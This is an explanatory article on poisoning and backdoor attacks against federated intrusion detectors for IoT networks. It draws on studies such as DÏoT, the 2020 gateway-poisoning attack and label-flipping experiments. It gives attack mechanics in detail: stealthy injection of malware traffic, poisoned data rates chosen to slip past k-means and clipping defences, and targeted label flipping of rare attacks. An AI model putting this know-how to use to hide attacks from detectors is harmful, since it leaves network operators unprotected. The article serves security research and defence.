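# Backdoors and targeted poisoning in federated intrusion detection for IoT devices and networks

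## How do members train one intrusion detector, and what does poisoning it mean?

A network intrusion detection system is hardware or software that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. Researchers have combined the two for the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning the cameras, smart plugs, sensors and industrial controllers on home and company networks. Many of these devices are easy to break into. A single household or plant rarely records enough traffic to train a good detector alone, and its owner may not want to share the recordings.

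The members of a federated intrusion detector ("clients" in most papers) are the home gateways, industrial sites or companies that train it. The devices whose traffic a member observes take no part in the training protocol. Each member trains the shared model and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a server called the aggregator, which combines the updates into the next version. Every member therefore has some influence over the detector that all the others rely on. Poisoning means using that influence to corrupt the detector. An attacker can make the detector useless or, less noticeably, make it ignore a few chosen attacks while still catching the rest.

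### What a detector reads

A network detector works on packets or flow records. A packet is a single unit of transmission, and its header gives details such as direction, port, length and protocol. A flow record summarizes a whole exchange between two machines in one row of numbers.

*Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (Agrawal, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) divides detection methods into signature-based and anomaly-based. Signature-based systems compare traffic with a library of known attack patterns and miss any attack not in it. Anomaly-based systems build a model of normal behaviour and flag departures from it, so they can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms.

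Federated detectors come in two designs that roughly follow this division. An anomaly detector trains on ordinary traffic without labels. A classifier trains on flows labelled "normal" or with the name of an attack, so it needs examples of the attacks it should recognise. An attacker has to poison the two designs differently. An anomaly detector has no labels to falsify, and it treats any traffic in its training data as normal. To poison a classifier, the attacker has to get the traffic mislabelled or find a way around the labels.

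### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard rule, with mobile phones in mind. Applied to intrusion detection, one round runs as follows:

1. The aggregator picks the members for this round, either all of them or a random fraction, and sends each the current shared model.
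2. Each member trains that model on its own traffic, usually with several passes over the data.
3. Each member returns the trained model, or equivalently its update, and reports how many examples it trained on.
4. The aggregator averages the returned models, weighting each by its number of examples.
5. The members receive the new model, use it to monitor their networks, and start from it in the next round.

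If member $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples and returned the model $w^k_{t+1}$, and if $n$ is the total number of examples across the round, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,u_k$, where $u_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ is the update of member $k$. This form is more convenient for thinking about attacks because it shows that each member shifts the shared model by its update times its weight.

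Every round begins with one common model because averaging neural networks can work badly when they start from different values. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random values, and the result was bad. When both models started from the same values, the average did better on the full training data than either model.

If ten members have 10,000 flows each, every member has a weight of one tenth. Suppose one model parameter starts at 0.50, nine members leave it there, and the tenth returns 0.60. The new shared value is 0.51, because averaging keeps only a tenth of that member's change. The change can still build up over repeated rounds. If the tenth member returns 0.60 every time and the others leave the parameter as they receive it, the shared value closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round and reaches about 0.565 after ten rounds.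 In practice, the other members pull the parameter back to the extent that their own data push it the other way, but that pull may be slight for traffic that no honest member has ever recorded.

If the tenth member holds 90,000 flows instead of 10,000, its weight is 90,000 out of 180,000, or one half, and the parameter jumps to 0.55 in a single round. A member can get the same result without owning the flows. As Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, members declare the size of their own datasets, and the aggregator has no effective means of checking, because the whole arrangement exists to keep it away from the data. *Federated Learning* (2021), a treatment of the subject from the standpoint of signal processing, describes this as a problem peculiar to federated training: an unreliable member can corrupt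 its own contribution and also the way in which the server processes it. (A dishonest member can also simply enlarge its update to offset the averaging.)

### Home gateways that learn normal traffic

In *DÏoT*, Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) describe what they believe is the first anomaly-based intrusion detection system to use federated learning. Its members are the gateways that connect a home or small office to the internet. Each gateway records the traffic of the devices behind it and identifies each device's type. The 33 consumer devices in the study fall into 23 types, and each type has its own model because devices such as smart plugs and cameras behave very differently. The aggregator is a central service, which the researchers imagine a company such as Microsoft or Google would run.

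DÏoT treats traffic somewhat like text. The gateway records seven characteristics of each packet, including its direction, its length and the time since the previous packet, and assigns a symbol to each combination. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a type of neural network for sequences, then estimates the probability of each symbol from the 20 before it. A packet counts as anomalous if this probability $p_i$ is below a threshold $\delta = 0.01$.

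One anomalous packet doesn't raise an alarm, because benign traffic contains odd packets too. The gateway examines windows of $w = 250$ packets and raises the alarm only if the anomalous share exceeds a second threshold, $\gamma = 0.5$:

$$\frac{|\{i : p_i < \delta\}|}{w} > \gamma.$$

Up to 125 anomalous packets in a window therefore pass without an alarm. The margin for malicious packets is probably smaller, since an unexpected packet also lowers the probability of the benign packets right after it. In 2020, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues used this margin to attack DÏoT in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*.

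Gateways gain from joining because each IoT device produces so little traffic. A model for two smart plugs needed just under 25 hours of traffic before its false alarms disappeared, and DÏoT estimates that with ten gateways contributing, 2.5 hours from each would be enough. On five devices deliberately infected with Mirai, malware that recruits IoT devices into botnets, DÏoT flagged 95.6% of the attack windows on average. It raised no false alarms during a week with 14 devices in real homes. The detection rate is probably slightly too high, because the same Mirai recordings were also used in choosing both thresholds. Detection varied by attack stage, from all the scanning traffic to 89% of the denial-of-service windows and only a third of the windows in which an infected device was waiting for commands.

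### Industrial sites that share labelled attacks

In *Federated Learning and Network Security*, Busnel and Lavaur distinguish federations of very many small participants from federations of a few institutions with larger datasets. They say most shared intrusion detection is closer to the second kind, and that organisations join because deep learning needs large, often labelled datasets, which very few of them have.

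In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) built an experiment of this kind around ten simulated oilfield sites. They drew a sample of 222,947 flows from Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial IoT traffic, and divided the training part among the sites. The flows belong to 15 classes: normal traffic and 14 types of attack. After they removed addresses and timestamps, each flow consisted of 80 numbers. A small neural network with 2,319 parameters assigns each flow to a class.

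They divided the data unevenly on purpose. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each member's data are a random draw from one common pool. Real members' data are non-IID, since one site sees password guessing every week and another has never seen it. Experimenters often simulate this by using a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a whole into random shares, to divide each class of traffic among the members. The smaller the distribution's parameter, the more each class is concentrated at a few members. With a parameter of 0.5, the sites in this study had between 6,572 and 38,532 flows over ten random runs, and attacks made up between 14% and 95% of a site's traffic.

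Data-weighted FedAvg would give a site at the top of that range almost six times the weight of one at the bottom, even if both reported their data sizes honestly. Non-IID data also cause honest updates to differ, so an aggregator can't treat an unusual update as proof of an attack.

The authors measured the benefit with macro-F1, which averages F1 over all classes with equal weight, so a rare attack counts as much as normal traffic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms for a class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's flows that the detector finds). Federated training reached a macro-F1 of 0.706, against 0.536 for a site that trained alone and 0.716 for a model trained on all the data in one place. It outperformed training alone in all ten runs.

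Most of the gain came from attacks that a site rarely encounters. Recall for man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two machines and relays their traffic, rose from 0.73 to 1.00, and recall for password attacks rose from 0.38 to 0.61. However, recall for SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into an input field, fell from 0.60 to 0.49, and recall for fingerprinting stayed close to 0.1 under every kind of training. The single-site recall figures come from only one site, and more than half the sampled flows are attacks, a far higher share than a working plant would normally encounter. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that a federation can spread knowledge of rare attacks, but the size of the gain on an operator's real traffic is unknown.

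### Sabotage, hidden attacks and how to plant them

Poisoning is older than federated learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which change the model's answers on a small set of inputs.

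Availability poisoning degrades the detector's overall performance. An attacker might use it to flood security staff with false alarms until they stop checking them, an effect Busnel and Lavaur call alert fatigue. But an operator who tracks precision, recall or F1 will usually notice the attack because those scores drop.

Targeted poisoning has a much less visible effect. Suppose the ten-site classifier labeled every man-in-the-middle attack as normal. That class has 1,214 flows in the sample, about half a percent of the total, so overall accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point. Macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, would fall by about one fifteenth, or 0.07. An operator might attribute these drops to a bad training run.

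Whatever the aim, an attacker can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a member's training data, but the training runs as intended. In model poisoning, a member alters the update directly before sending it. Shi and colleagues also distinguish attacks on training data from attacks on parameters, and their examples of parameter attacks include reversing the sign of an update and enlarging it.

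Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning against a classifier, and it can serve either aim. Aljumaily and colleagues include a version in which dishonest sites replace each label with the next one on the list, which merely confuses the detector. In another, the sites relabel every attack as normal. Targeted label flipping labels only chosen attacks as benign, so the model learns to let them through.

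A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes the model classify chosen inputs as benign while otherwise working normally. Often the attacker ties it to a trigger, a pattern added to the input, such as an unusual value in one or two fields of a flow record. The detector then misses an attack flow that carries the trigger but still flags the same flow without it. Other backdoors need no trigger because the model accepts the chosen attack traffic unmodified. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use "backdoor" in this sense, for malware traffic that the anomaly detector has learned to accept as normal. Triggerless backdoors are hard to distinguish from other targeted poisoning, and papers draw the line in different places.

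### Measuring a poisoned detector

Suppose an operator tests a poisoned detector on 2,000 flows, with these invented results:

| Test traffic | Called benign | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (1,000 flows) | 980 | 20 |
| Other attacks (900 flows) | 45 | 855 |
| The attacker's chosen attack (100 flows) | 95 | 5 |

The attack success rate (ASR), calculated from the bottom row alone, is the share of the attacker's chosen malicious inputs that the model classifies as benign, here 95%. Clean performance comes from the other two rows. The detector raises a false alarm on 2% of benign flows, catches 95% of the other attacks, and classifies about 96.6% of this traffic correctly overall. If the operator's test data contain no examples of the chosen attack, or none with the trigger, the operator sees only these two rows and the detector appears to work well.

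An attack success rate (ASR) shows little about the effect of poisoning unless it is compared with the share of the same inputs that the detector missed beforehand. In a classifier with many attack classes, only attack inputs classified as "normal" count towards the ASR. If the model mistakes a fingerprinting flow for a port scan, recall for the fingerprinting class falls, but the error doesn't count towards the ASR because the detector still raises an alarm.

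Papers define clean performance differently. The 2020 attack paper reports backdoor accuracy, which corresponds to the ASR, and main task accuracy, which is the share of normal traffic that the detector accepts as normal. Neither figure measures whether the detector still catches other attacks, so a detector that classified all traffic as benign would score 100% on both.

Two more ratios describe how much poison an attack needs. The poisoned data rate is the amount of malicious training traffic divided by the amount of benign traffic it is mixed into, so 30 malicious packets among 100 benign ones give a rate of 30%, although they make up 23% of the mixture. The poisoned member share is the fraction of members whose updates carry the poison, including honest members who unknowingly trained on bad data.

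### A hacked device or a dishonest member

How much of this an attacker can do depends on which devices they control. An attacker who has hacked a camera behind an honest gateway controls only what the camera sends. The gateway records that traffic, trains on it as the protocol prescribes, and sends an update that the attacker cannot edit. The malicious traffic must also be sparse enough to evade the current detector, because the gateway excludes flagged traffic from its training data.

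This route suits an anomaly detector, which by definition treats the traffic in its training data as normal. It is weaker against a classifier, because someone else assigns the labels. NIST calls attacks in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels clean-label poisoning. The route also exists outside homes. Operators of industrial control systems often retrain their detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with slow changes in its signals, and NIST notes that an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining.

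A dishonest member can relabel its data, add triggers, rewrite its update and misstate how many examples it holds. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that such a member can submit any update, coordinate with other dishonest members and adapt to whatever the aggregator makes public about its checks.

DÏoT assumes that no gateway is compromised, on the grounds that a gateway is a security device and the network behind it loses its protection once an attacker controls it. This reasoning covers only the household with the hacked gateway. Other households are still protected at that point, but their gateways will load the next shared model, which has the hacked gateway's update averaged into it.

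## Can hacked devices poison the detector when every gateway is honest?

At least in simulation, an attacker who controls enough ordinary devices can teach a federated anomaly detector to accept malware traffic without compromising any gateway. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in 2020 against DÏoT, an anomaly detector for home gateways, in what appears to be the first study of the attack on a federated IoT detector. With hacked devices behind a quarter of the gateways, the shared model came to accept all of the attacker's malware traffic, even though the aggregator was screening the submitted models.

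The attack works because a home gateway's training data starts at the devices, so the gateway can follow the protocol exactly and still train on bad data. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) notes that, in federated detectors generally, an outsider who controls any part of an honest member's data pipeline can poison that member's contribution.

### From one device to every gateway

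The attacker needs at least one hacked device behind each gateway whose update is to carry the poison. Attackers may also connect devices of their own. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, including its parameters, but can't alter it, and that fewer than half of the gateways have a hacked device behind them. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The hacked device carries on with its normal work and mixes a little malware traffic into it.
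2. The gateway checks the mixture with the current shared model. The malicious part is too small to raise an alarm, so the gateway keeps the mixture as training data.
3. The gateway trains on the mixture, and its update enters the average.
4. Every gateway, including those with no hacked device, receives a model that is slightly more tolerant of the malware. Further rounds increase the tolerance.

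If $G$ is the shared model and $D_i$ the benign traffic at gateway $i$, the gateway ought to compute $W_i = \mathrm{Train}(G, D_i)$. With the attacker's traffic $D_A$ in the recording, it computes

$$W'_i = \mathrm{Train}(G,\; D_i + D_A).$$

The attacker's main control is the poisoned data rate, $|D_A|/|D_i|$. A higher rate plants the backdoor more reliably but makes the attack easier to catch, because the gateway may detect the traffic and the aggregator may flag the resulting model as unusual.

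This rules out running the malware at full speed during the poisoning. In the DÏoT recordings, Nguyen and colleagues measured about 750 packets per second from Mirai-infected devices scanning for new victims, and the detector raised an alarm after 166 milliseconds on average. A simulated gateway in the 2020 study holds about 3,000 benign packets, or roughly two hours of traffic according to the slides for the conference talk, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System*. At a rate of 20%, the device can add 600 malicious packets in that time, while a full-speed scan would send that many in under a second.

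### Why the detector learns the malware as normal

Training makes DÏoT's network assign a higher probability to any packet sequence in the recording. Nobody labels the packets, so the only safeguard is the gateway's check with the current model.

The network doesn't have to learn the malware very well, either. In an example from the DÏoT study, malicious packets from an infected smart plug had probabilities below 0.01%. Poisoning has to raise such values about a hundredfold to reach DÏoT's threshold of 1%, but even 1% is a low probability. Training on honest gateways' recordings probably does little to counteract the poisoning, since they contain no examples of what normally follows a malware packet.

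The model accepts the malware's own packet sequences, so the attacker doesn't need to add a backdoor trigger to them later. However, the backdoor covers only traffic resembling the poisoned training data, so a model trained to accept Mirai's scanning might well still flag its floods.

DÏoT assumes that a new device stays clean after its release for long enough that the gateways can learn its normal behaviour. This clean period protects the initial model, but the gateways retrain regularly, and a device hacked a year later can contaminate the retraining.

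### How much malware escapes notice

The 2020 study used benign traffic recorded from 18 devices in a smart home and 28 in an office, and traffic from five devices infected with Mirai. The Mirai traffic covered 13 types of attack activity. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the benign traffic into 24 device types and divided the data for each type among simulated gateways.

To measure how much malware the detector would miss, they took 7,688 windows of 250 packets from five device types and gradually increased the malicious traffic in each until the detector raised an alarm. On average, it raised no alarm up to a poisoned data rate of 36.7 ± 6.5%. A rate of 36.7% means that about 27% of the mixture is malware, or 67 packets in a window of 250. (In reporting this result, the paper says the system misidentifies the malware as "malicious", an obvious slip for "benign".)

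DÏoT's alarm rule would allow nearly twice as many anomalous packets. If the 2020 study kept that rule, the difference probably comes from benign packets that look improbable because they follow a malware packet.

An attacker who stays below the average limit can still raise an alarm. If the ± figure is a standard deviation across windows and the limits are normally distributed, a rate of 35% would raise an alarm in about 40% of windows, while a rate of 20% would do so in fewer than 1%. The next result uses a rate of 35%.

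### How many gateways it takes

For the main test, Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 gateways, all training the model for one device type, a Netatmo weather station. With hacked devices behind 20 of the gateways and a poisoned data rate of 35%, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100%, and the model still accepted all benign traffic. The attack fell short when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected. Between these points, according to the slides, an attacker with a smaller share of affected gateways needs a higher poisoned data rate.

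The aggregator did not filter the models in this test. When the researchers added a clustering defence, it caught the attack at a rate of 30%, so the 35% result doesn't show that the attack would get past such a defence.

The clustering test again used 100 gateways, 25 of them affected. The aggregator measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of submitted models, used k-means clustering to split the models into two groups, and discarded the smaller group. This worked at a data rate of 30% because the poisoned models were far enough from the honest ones. At 20% it failed, and the ASR reached 100% after three rounds. The researchers recommend that an attacker facing this defence use a rate above 10% and no higher than 20%.

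They also tried clipping with noise, in which the aggregator shrinks any update longer than a fixed bound, averages the updates, and adds random noise to every parameter of the result. Clipping is meant to stop a member from enlarging its update, and the noise to blur small planted changes. The bound was 2, chosen from the lengths of honest updates. Clipping probably had little to remove, because an honest gateway training normally on slightly contaminated data produces an update of ordinary length. The attack reached 100% after four rounds at data rates of 20% and above, even with the strongest noise. In the slides, the defence fails at a lower rate, 15%.

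| Check by the aggregator | Gateways affected | Poisoned data rate | Malware in all training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 35% | 6.5% | ASR 100% |
| k-means | 25 of 100 | 20% | 4.8% | ASR 100% after 3 rounds |
| k-means | 25 of 100 | 30% | 7.0% | Poisoned models filtered out |
| Clipping and noise | 25 of 100 | 20% | 4.8% | ASR 100% after 4 rounds |

The strongest noise also cut accuracy on benign traffic to 94.2%, which would be intolerable in a home. In the DÏoT study, a false alarm rate of 0.67% meant about eight alarms a day for 14 devices. If the two studies count errors the same way, an error rate of 5.8% would mean around 70 a day.

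These tests are weaker evidence against other defences. Nguyen and colleagues used k-means to represent a family of methods that includes Krum, but Krum works differently. It picks the single model closest to its neighbours and discards the rest, so the tests don't establish whether it would have failed too. *FLAME* (2021), a later defence by the same team, drops the fixed division into two groups, partly because it throws out honest models when nobody is attacking.

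### The quantities involved

At a rate of 20%, 600 malicious packets join 3,000 benign ones, so a sixth of the affected gateway's data is malware. With 25 affected gateways out of 100, the federation trains on 300,000 benign packets and 15,000 malicious ones. Malware then makes up

$$\frac{25 \times 600}{100 \times 3{,}000 + 25 \times 600} = \frac{15{,}000}{315{,}000} \approx 4.8\%$$

of all the training data. That was enough for an ASR of 100%.

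Injecting traffic also slightly increases the affected gateways' influence under FedAvg, since each now reports 3,600 packets. Together, the 25 gateways receive 28.6% of the total weight instead of 25%, even though they all report their packet counts accurately.

However, 20 or 25 gateways in every hundred is a lot. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) cites a Nokia report of a 2% monthly infection rate in residential networks since 2019. The 2020 attack already fell short at 5%. But the comparison is imperfect because DÏoT trains a separate model for each device type, so the relevant share is of the gateways that have that type of device, not of all gateways. If one camera model has a factory password that its owners never change, malware could infect a large fraction of the homes that have it while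 the overall infection rate stays low.

### Slow poisoning before federated learning

Researchers had poisoned centrally trained anomaly detectors in a similar way more than a decade earlier. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four directions in which traffic volumes on the network's links varied most, and it raised an alarm when new traffic strayed too far from them.

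The attacker wanted to launch a denial-of-service attack along one route without being noticed. In the week before, a compromised site added junk traffic of varying volume to that route. The extra variation tilted the learned directions towards the route, so a surge there no longer looked unusual. The detector missed 4% of attacks without poisoning, and 24% when the poisoning increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. In a slower version, which the researchers called a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks and evaded detection half of the time. The group later presented a defence in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

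*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives a limit on this kind of attack for a simple detector. The detector represents each web request as a point, averages recent points, and flags any point farther than a radius $r$ from that average, so the region it treats as normal is a ball. An attacker who sends points just inside the ball's edge moves its centre towards the attack that the attacker wants the detector to accept later.

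If the detector averages over $n$ points, each well-placed attack point moves the centre by $1/n$ of a radius. When the attacker controls all incoming data, $i$ attack points move the centre by $i/n$ radii, so any attack eventually gets through. Normal traffic changes this. Once the centre has moved by $D$ radii, each normal point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. If a fraction $\nu$ of the incoming points are malicious, push and pull balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, or

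$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The right-hand side is the poisoned data rate, which is malicious traffic divided by benign traffic. At a rate of 20%, an attacker can move this detector's centre by at most a fifth of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on requests to a real web server and 20 types of exploit. For one exploit, it predicted that the attacker would need to control 15.2% of the traffic. The simulated attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across all 20 exploits, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

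Applied to the 2020 figures, this result implies that the 16.7% malware share at one affected gateway would be enough to slip any of the 20 exploits past the simple detector, but the 4.8% share across the whole federation wouldn't be enough for any. Averaging over honest gateways would therefore have protected the simple detector, but it didn't protect DÏoT, which uses a neural network. A likely reason is that all normal traffic affects the simple detector's single centre, while a neural network can learn an additional pattern and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. The traffic and the detectors are very different, so the comparison helps explain the mechanism but doesn't give a safe percentage for IoT networks.

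Kloft and Laskov also propose watching the false alarm rate. In their detector, moving the ball towards an attack eventually leaves normal requests outside it on the other side, and these raise alarms. This check would have missed the 2020 attack, because the poisoned model raised no alarms on benign traffic in the test without defences.

### How far the simulation carries over

The traffic was real, but the federation was simulated. A hundred gateways with two hours of data each need just over eight days of recording, so the hundred homes may represent only one or two physical weather stations. Real households use their devices differently, which would make the honest models vary more. That would probably make poisoned models harder to identify, though it could also change how quickly the shared model learns the backdoor.

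The malware traffic must have come from other devices, because the DÏoT study found that Mirai could infect only five of the 33 devices it tested, and this type of weather station wasn't one of them. The researchers apparently combined recordings of the station with recordings of infected cameras, plugs and a router. An actual attacker would need different malware or a device that imitates the station. Where the malware packets fall in the normal traffic may also matter, because a model that predicts from the last 20 packets learns something different from scattered malware packets than from the long unbroken runs that a full-speed attack produces.

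Slow poisoning doesn't always work on neural detectors. In the same month, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported on a centrally trained detector for industrial plants. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, so a poor reconstruction signals an anomaly. The attacker controlled a sensor, knew everything about the detector, and gradually fed it false readings. As in DÏoT, the detector was retrained only on data that had raised no alert. The poisoning hid a few kinds of attack of limited size, but it failed to hide any of the ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a widely used industrial dataset. The physics of the plant ties its sensor readings together, so a false value for one sensor tends to conflict with the rest. A hacked camera faces no comparable constraint on the packets it sends.

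Independent replications of the 2020 experiment are hard to find, and the closest later work partly supports the opposite conclusion. Kamiguchi and Nishio also study gateways that train without labels while infected devices contaminate their recordings, but they regard averaging as a protection. Federated learning tends to neglect patterns that only a few participants have seen. This is normally a fault, but they use it to keep the model from learning malware traffic. Their system, FLANDRE, also filters the gateways' models. After some initial rounds, the aggregator sorts the models into two groups and excludes the group farther from the shared model.

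In a representative test on ToN_IoT, a public dataset of IoT traffic, FLANDRE reached an F1 score of 0.969, which is 0.004 below a detector trained on clean data. LOE-S, an earlier method for training on contaminated data, reached 0.916. On two other datasets, FLANDRE scored 0.838 and 0.823, while LOE-S scored 0.742 and 0.586.

This contradicts the 2020 result less directly than it might seem. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging weakened the attack when few gateways were affected, and FLANDRE assumes that only a small fraction of devices are infected. The detectors also differ. FLANDRE uses Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map normal flows close to a common centre and that descends from the simple detector Kloft and Laskov analysed. Most importantly, Kamiguchi and Nishio describe ordinary infections, whereas the 2020 attacker chooses the amount of malware so that the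 poisoned models stay close to the honest ones. At a data rate of 20%, that attacker got past a filter that splits the models into two groups.

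## What happens when a member labels attack traffic as benign?

Hacked devices could poison DÏoT because nobody labels the traffic it learns from. A classifier trains on labeled traffic, but each member of the federation labels its own, and the aggregator never sees the labels. A dishonest member can label its recorded port scans as normal, train as the protocol prescribes, and send in the resulting update. This kind of targeted label flipping doesn't require the member to rewrite its update or know anything about the other members' data.

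*Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025) found that the effects of label flipping in federated intrusion detection range from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how many passes each member makes over its data in a round). An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2024), found that targeted flips in particular can do significant damage.

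Much of this variation probably comes from the other members' labels. When one member marks a port scan as benign, the port scans that honest members have labelled correctly counteract it, so the outcome depends on how many of those there are.

### How wrong labels move the boundary

The simplest classifier labels each flow as benign or malicious. It computes a score for the flow, converts the score into a probability $p$ that the flow is benign, and raises an alarm if $p$ is below one half. The decision boundary is the set of points where $p$ equals one half.

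Training moves this boundary. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, a flow labelled benign pushes its own score up with a force of $1-p$, and a flow labelled malicious pushes its score down with a force of $p$. Examples that the model already gets right therefore have little effect. If the shared model catches port scans and gives them a $p$ of 0.02, the attack runs as follows:

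1. The dishonest member labels its port scans benign, and each one pushes the score up with a force of 0.98.
2. After enough training steps, the boundary in the member's copy of the model has moved past the port scans, so that copy now treats them as benign.
3. The aggregator averages all the copies, and the shared boundary moves part of the way.
4. Honest members with port scans of their own start the next round from the shifted model. Because $p$ has risen, their correctly labelled scans now push back harder.

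The attacker has a large advantage at first. When $p$ is 0.02, one mislabelled scan pushes as hard as 49 correctly labelled ones. The advantage shrinks as $p$ rises, and eventually the two sides balance. If $q$ is the share of the federation's port scans that carry the wrong label, this happens when

$$q(1-p) = (1-q)\,p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p = q.$$

The detector keeps catching port scans unless more than half of the federation's examples are mislabeled. This threshold is exact only if each member takes a single training step on all its data between averages, and if the model can adjust its score for port scans without affecting other traffic. For a real neural network, it is a rough guide.

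A detector with many attack classes has a smaller margin. Suppose a group of flows could belong to either of two similar web attacks, and the model assigns a probability of 30% to each attack and 40% to "normal". "Normal" is the most probable class, so the detector raises no alarm, even though the two attacks have a combined probability of 60%.

The balance also suggests why targeted flips do more harm than random ones. A member with 10,000 flows that flips 1,000 labels at random corrupts about a tenth of its examples in every class. If it flips only port scan labels instead, the same 1,000 flips may corrupt every port scan it has.

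### Common attacks and rare ones

The following invented federation has ten members with 10,000 flows each, one of them dishonest:

| Attack | Flows the dishonest member labels benign | Flows honest members label correctly | Share with the wrong label | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | Detector still catches it |
| Man-in-the-middle | 300 | 100 | 75% | Detector misses it |
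| An attack only this member has recorded | 50 | 0 | 100% | Detector misses it |

Port scans are hard to hide by labelling them benign, because every honest member has recorded them and labelled them correctly. Fifty mislabelled flows may be enough to hide an attack that no honest member has recorded, because the training data has no correct labels to offset them. A trigger backdoor exploits the same lack of correctly labelled examples, since honest members hold no traffic that carries the attacker's trigger.

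In the ten-site oilfield experiment, sharing helped most with attacks that a single site rarely sees. Those are also the attacks on which one dishonest site can have the most influence.

Mislabelling can also weaken the detection of common attacks. A dishonest member can run port scans on its own network and record as many as it likes. If all 10,000 of its flows were mislabelled scans, they would outnumber the 9,000 correctly labelled ones and make up 53% of all scan flows. But the member would then be contributing nothing except scans, so an aggregator that checks updates might flag it.

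How easily a member can hide an attack depends on the attack's features as well as its frequency. If a rare attack resembles a common one, honest labels on the common attack help the detector catch both. An attack that resembles ordinary traffic is easier to hide, because the decision boundary has to move only a short way and honest members' benign flows already push it in the direction the attacker wants. These effects may explain part of what Lavaur and colleagues attribute to the dataset.

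Longer training between averaging rounds probably helps an attacker who has few examples. With enough passes over its data, a member's copy can learn to label port scans as benign with almost full confidence, whether the member holds 300 of them or 3,000. The average then depends more on the member's overall weight than on its number of port scans. But honest members also train for longer, which undoes more of the previous round's damage, so the net effect is hard to predict without an experiment.

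Busnel and Lavaur point out that an attacker can poison one round or many, and can raise the share of poisoned data gradually. For a common attack, the balance between flipped and correct labels implies that the attacker has to keep flipping labels to keep the attack undetected. Once the flipping stops, only correct labels remain, and they change the model most when it is most wrong, so detection should return fairly quickly. If no honest member has recorded the attack, nothing in the training data directly corrects the error.

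### Two dishonest sites out of ten

In their oilfield experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues tested the broadest version of the attack, with two of the ten sites relabelling every attack flow as normal. The aggregator used FedAvg with no defence. Macro-F1 fell from 0.706 ± 0.008 to 0.689 ± 0.014 (95% confidence intervals over ten runs). The intervals overlap slightly, but each poisoned run used the same division of data as a clean run, so the comparison is more precise than the intervals suggest.

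Replacing each label with the next one on the list lowered macro-F1 more, to 0.673. Direct model poisoning did far more damage than either attack. When the two sites reversed their updates and enlarged them fourfold, macro-F1 fell to 0.091.

A small loss is roughly what one would expect, because two sites hold a fifth of each attack class on average. The uneven division of the data means that they sometimes hold much more. If the Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5 divides each class independently among the ten sites, the joint share of two sites follows a Beta(1, 4) distribution, and the chance that it exceeds one half is

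$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

With 14 attack classes, this means that most flows in about one class per run have the wrong label. If the detector had lost every such class completely, macro-F1 would have fallen by about 0.04 on average, but the measured loss was only 0.017. Flipping therefore did less damage than the simple balance predicts, perhaps because correct labels on one attack helped the detector recognise similar ones.

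### Why macro-F1 can't count the missed attacks

A loss of 0.017 sounds harmless, but it doesn't reveal how many attacks got through. Macro-F1 averages 15 classes, so the F1 scores of all the classes together fell by about 0.255. Many different errors could produce that total. The next table gives three of them, using the sizes of the classes in the test data and assuming that the detector originally made no mistakes on normal traffic or on the two attacks in the first two rows. (In clean training, its recall for all three classes rounds to 1.00.)

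| Error that lowers macro-F1 by 0.017 | Test flows in the class | Attack flows that no longer raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Calling man-in-the-middle flows normal | 243 | About 100 |
| Calling UDP flood flows normal | About 2,000 | About 760 |
| Mistaking attacks for other attacks | Any | None |

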